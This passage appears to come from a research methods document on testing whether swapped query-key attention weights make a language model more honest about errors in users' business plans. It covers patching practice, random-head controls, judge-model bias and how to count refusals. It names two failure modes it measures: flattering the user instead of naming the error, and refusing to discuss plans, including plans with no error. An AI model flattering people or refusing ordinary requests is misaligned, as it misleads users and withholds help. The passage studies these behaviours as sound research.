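Key-value groups don't cause problems when the experimenter swaps the QK weights of whole layers, but they matter in follow-up tests on single heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, four heads share each key matrix, so copying one head's keys changes attention in three others. Those heads then attend differently even though their own inputs and queries are the same. The smallest unit for a fair test is therefore the whole group, with its four query matrices and one key matrix swapped and its shared V matrix left in place.

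With rotary position encoding, no single product matrix describes a head at every distance between tokens. Copying the query and key matrices whole avoids this problem as long as both checkpoints use the same rotation settings, which developers sometimes change to handle longer texts. A hybrid with mismatched settings may work on short prompts and fail on long ones, so the test should repeat some prompts with harmless text inserted between the error and the question.

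### Tracing the effect to particular heads

If the QK weights matter, activation patching can help show which heads are involved. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the result can depend on the comparison's setup. They recommend comparing pairs of natural prompts rather than adding noise. Here, one prompt could contain a plan with the correct total, and the other could contain a plan with a wrong total of the same token length.

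Noise can disturb the mechanism under study. In the task with Mary and John, the heads that copy the name put 0.58 of their attention on it in clean prompts. Swapping one name kept this pattern but reversed the roles of the two names, while noise left attention split between the names at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide the copying heads then brought back the full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

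Zhang and Nanda also prefer the difference between two logits to the probability of one answer. In one test, the probability of the right name was already 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03, and measuring probability did not reveal a head that reduces the model's preference for the right answer. To measure honesty, the experimenter could compare the log-probabilities of two fixed replies, one that points out the error and one that praises the plan. This comparison should supplement the model's written answers, since the model may write neither reply.

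Patching several neighbouring layers together can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. For facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect from joint patching was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, depending on the number of layers. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers, but the hybrid test starts with all layers at once because fine-tuning may spread many small changes over the network. When the test narrows to a few layers, the experimenter should describe any effect of changing them together as a joint effect.

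*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a more specific way to disable attention, which is to make a head attend equally to every token up to the current one. As with the disturbed QK weights in Zhou and colleagues' refusal tests, honesty could fall because the head outputs a blend of all those tokens rather than because it can no longer choose among them.

### Random controls that hit relevant layers

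Random heads or layers are a fair control only if they exclude the mechanism and are no easier for the model to lose than the ones being tested. The cue-following study failed its own control rule because some random sets included an important layer. In another of its runs, a bug caused six of eight random sets to overlap the layers under test or those containing the reader heads. When this happens, a few controls have effects about as large as the chosen set's, so the experimenter should list what each control contains before running it.

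Gong and colleagues used stricter controls. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the model's predictions. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads, so general damage could not explain the original result. The number of controls also limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the chosen set were no different from 20 random ones, it would still beat all 20 by chance 1 time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. With five random sets, the chance is 1 in 6.

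The placebo runs are the control in the full hybrid test. Their new QK weights have had about as much training as those from the honesty runs, so if they raise honesty just as much, the effect does not come from learning honesty.

### Judges and refusals

A judge model might reward a careful tone instead of honesty. If so, scores would rise with answer length or the number of caveats, while the share of answers that name the error stayed the same. The experimenter can test for this by rewriting some answers in a different style with the same content and having the judge score both versions. Asking the judge whether an answer identifies the wrong total, rather than how honest it is, leaves less room for style to affect the score.

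Even an unbiased judge's mistakes increase the number of prompts the experiment needs. If the judge misclassifies 10% of answers in each direction, true rates of 50% and 60% appear as 50% and 58%, and the required sample rises from 385 to about 605 prompts per model. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than another can also make two models appear to differ when they don't. Gupta and colleagues found that accuracy varied between models when they read answers from the probabilities of option letters. These answers matched the text the models wrote on 94% to 100% of prompts for most tuned models, but on only 60% to 93% for base models in plain text. The experiment therefore needs human labels for a sample of answers from every hybrid.

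The experimenter should count refusals separately, because a model that declines to discuss a business plan has neither flattered the user nor pointed out the error. The experimenter should calculate the rates of flattery and of naming the error over all the flawed plans, including those the model refuses to discuss, and also report refusals on plans with no error. If new QK weights raise refusals on both kinds of plan without making the model name more errors, they have changed its willingness to answer but not its honesty.
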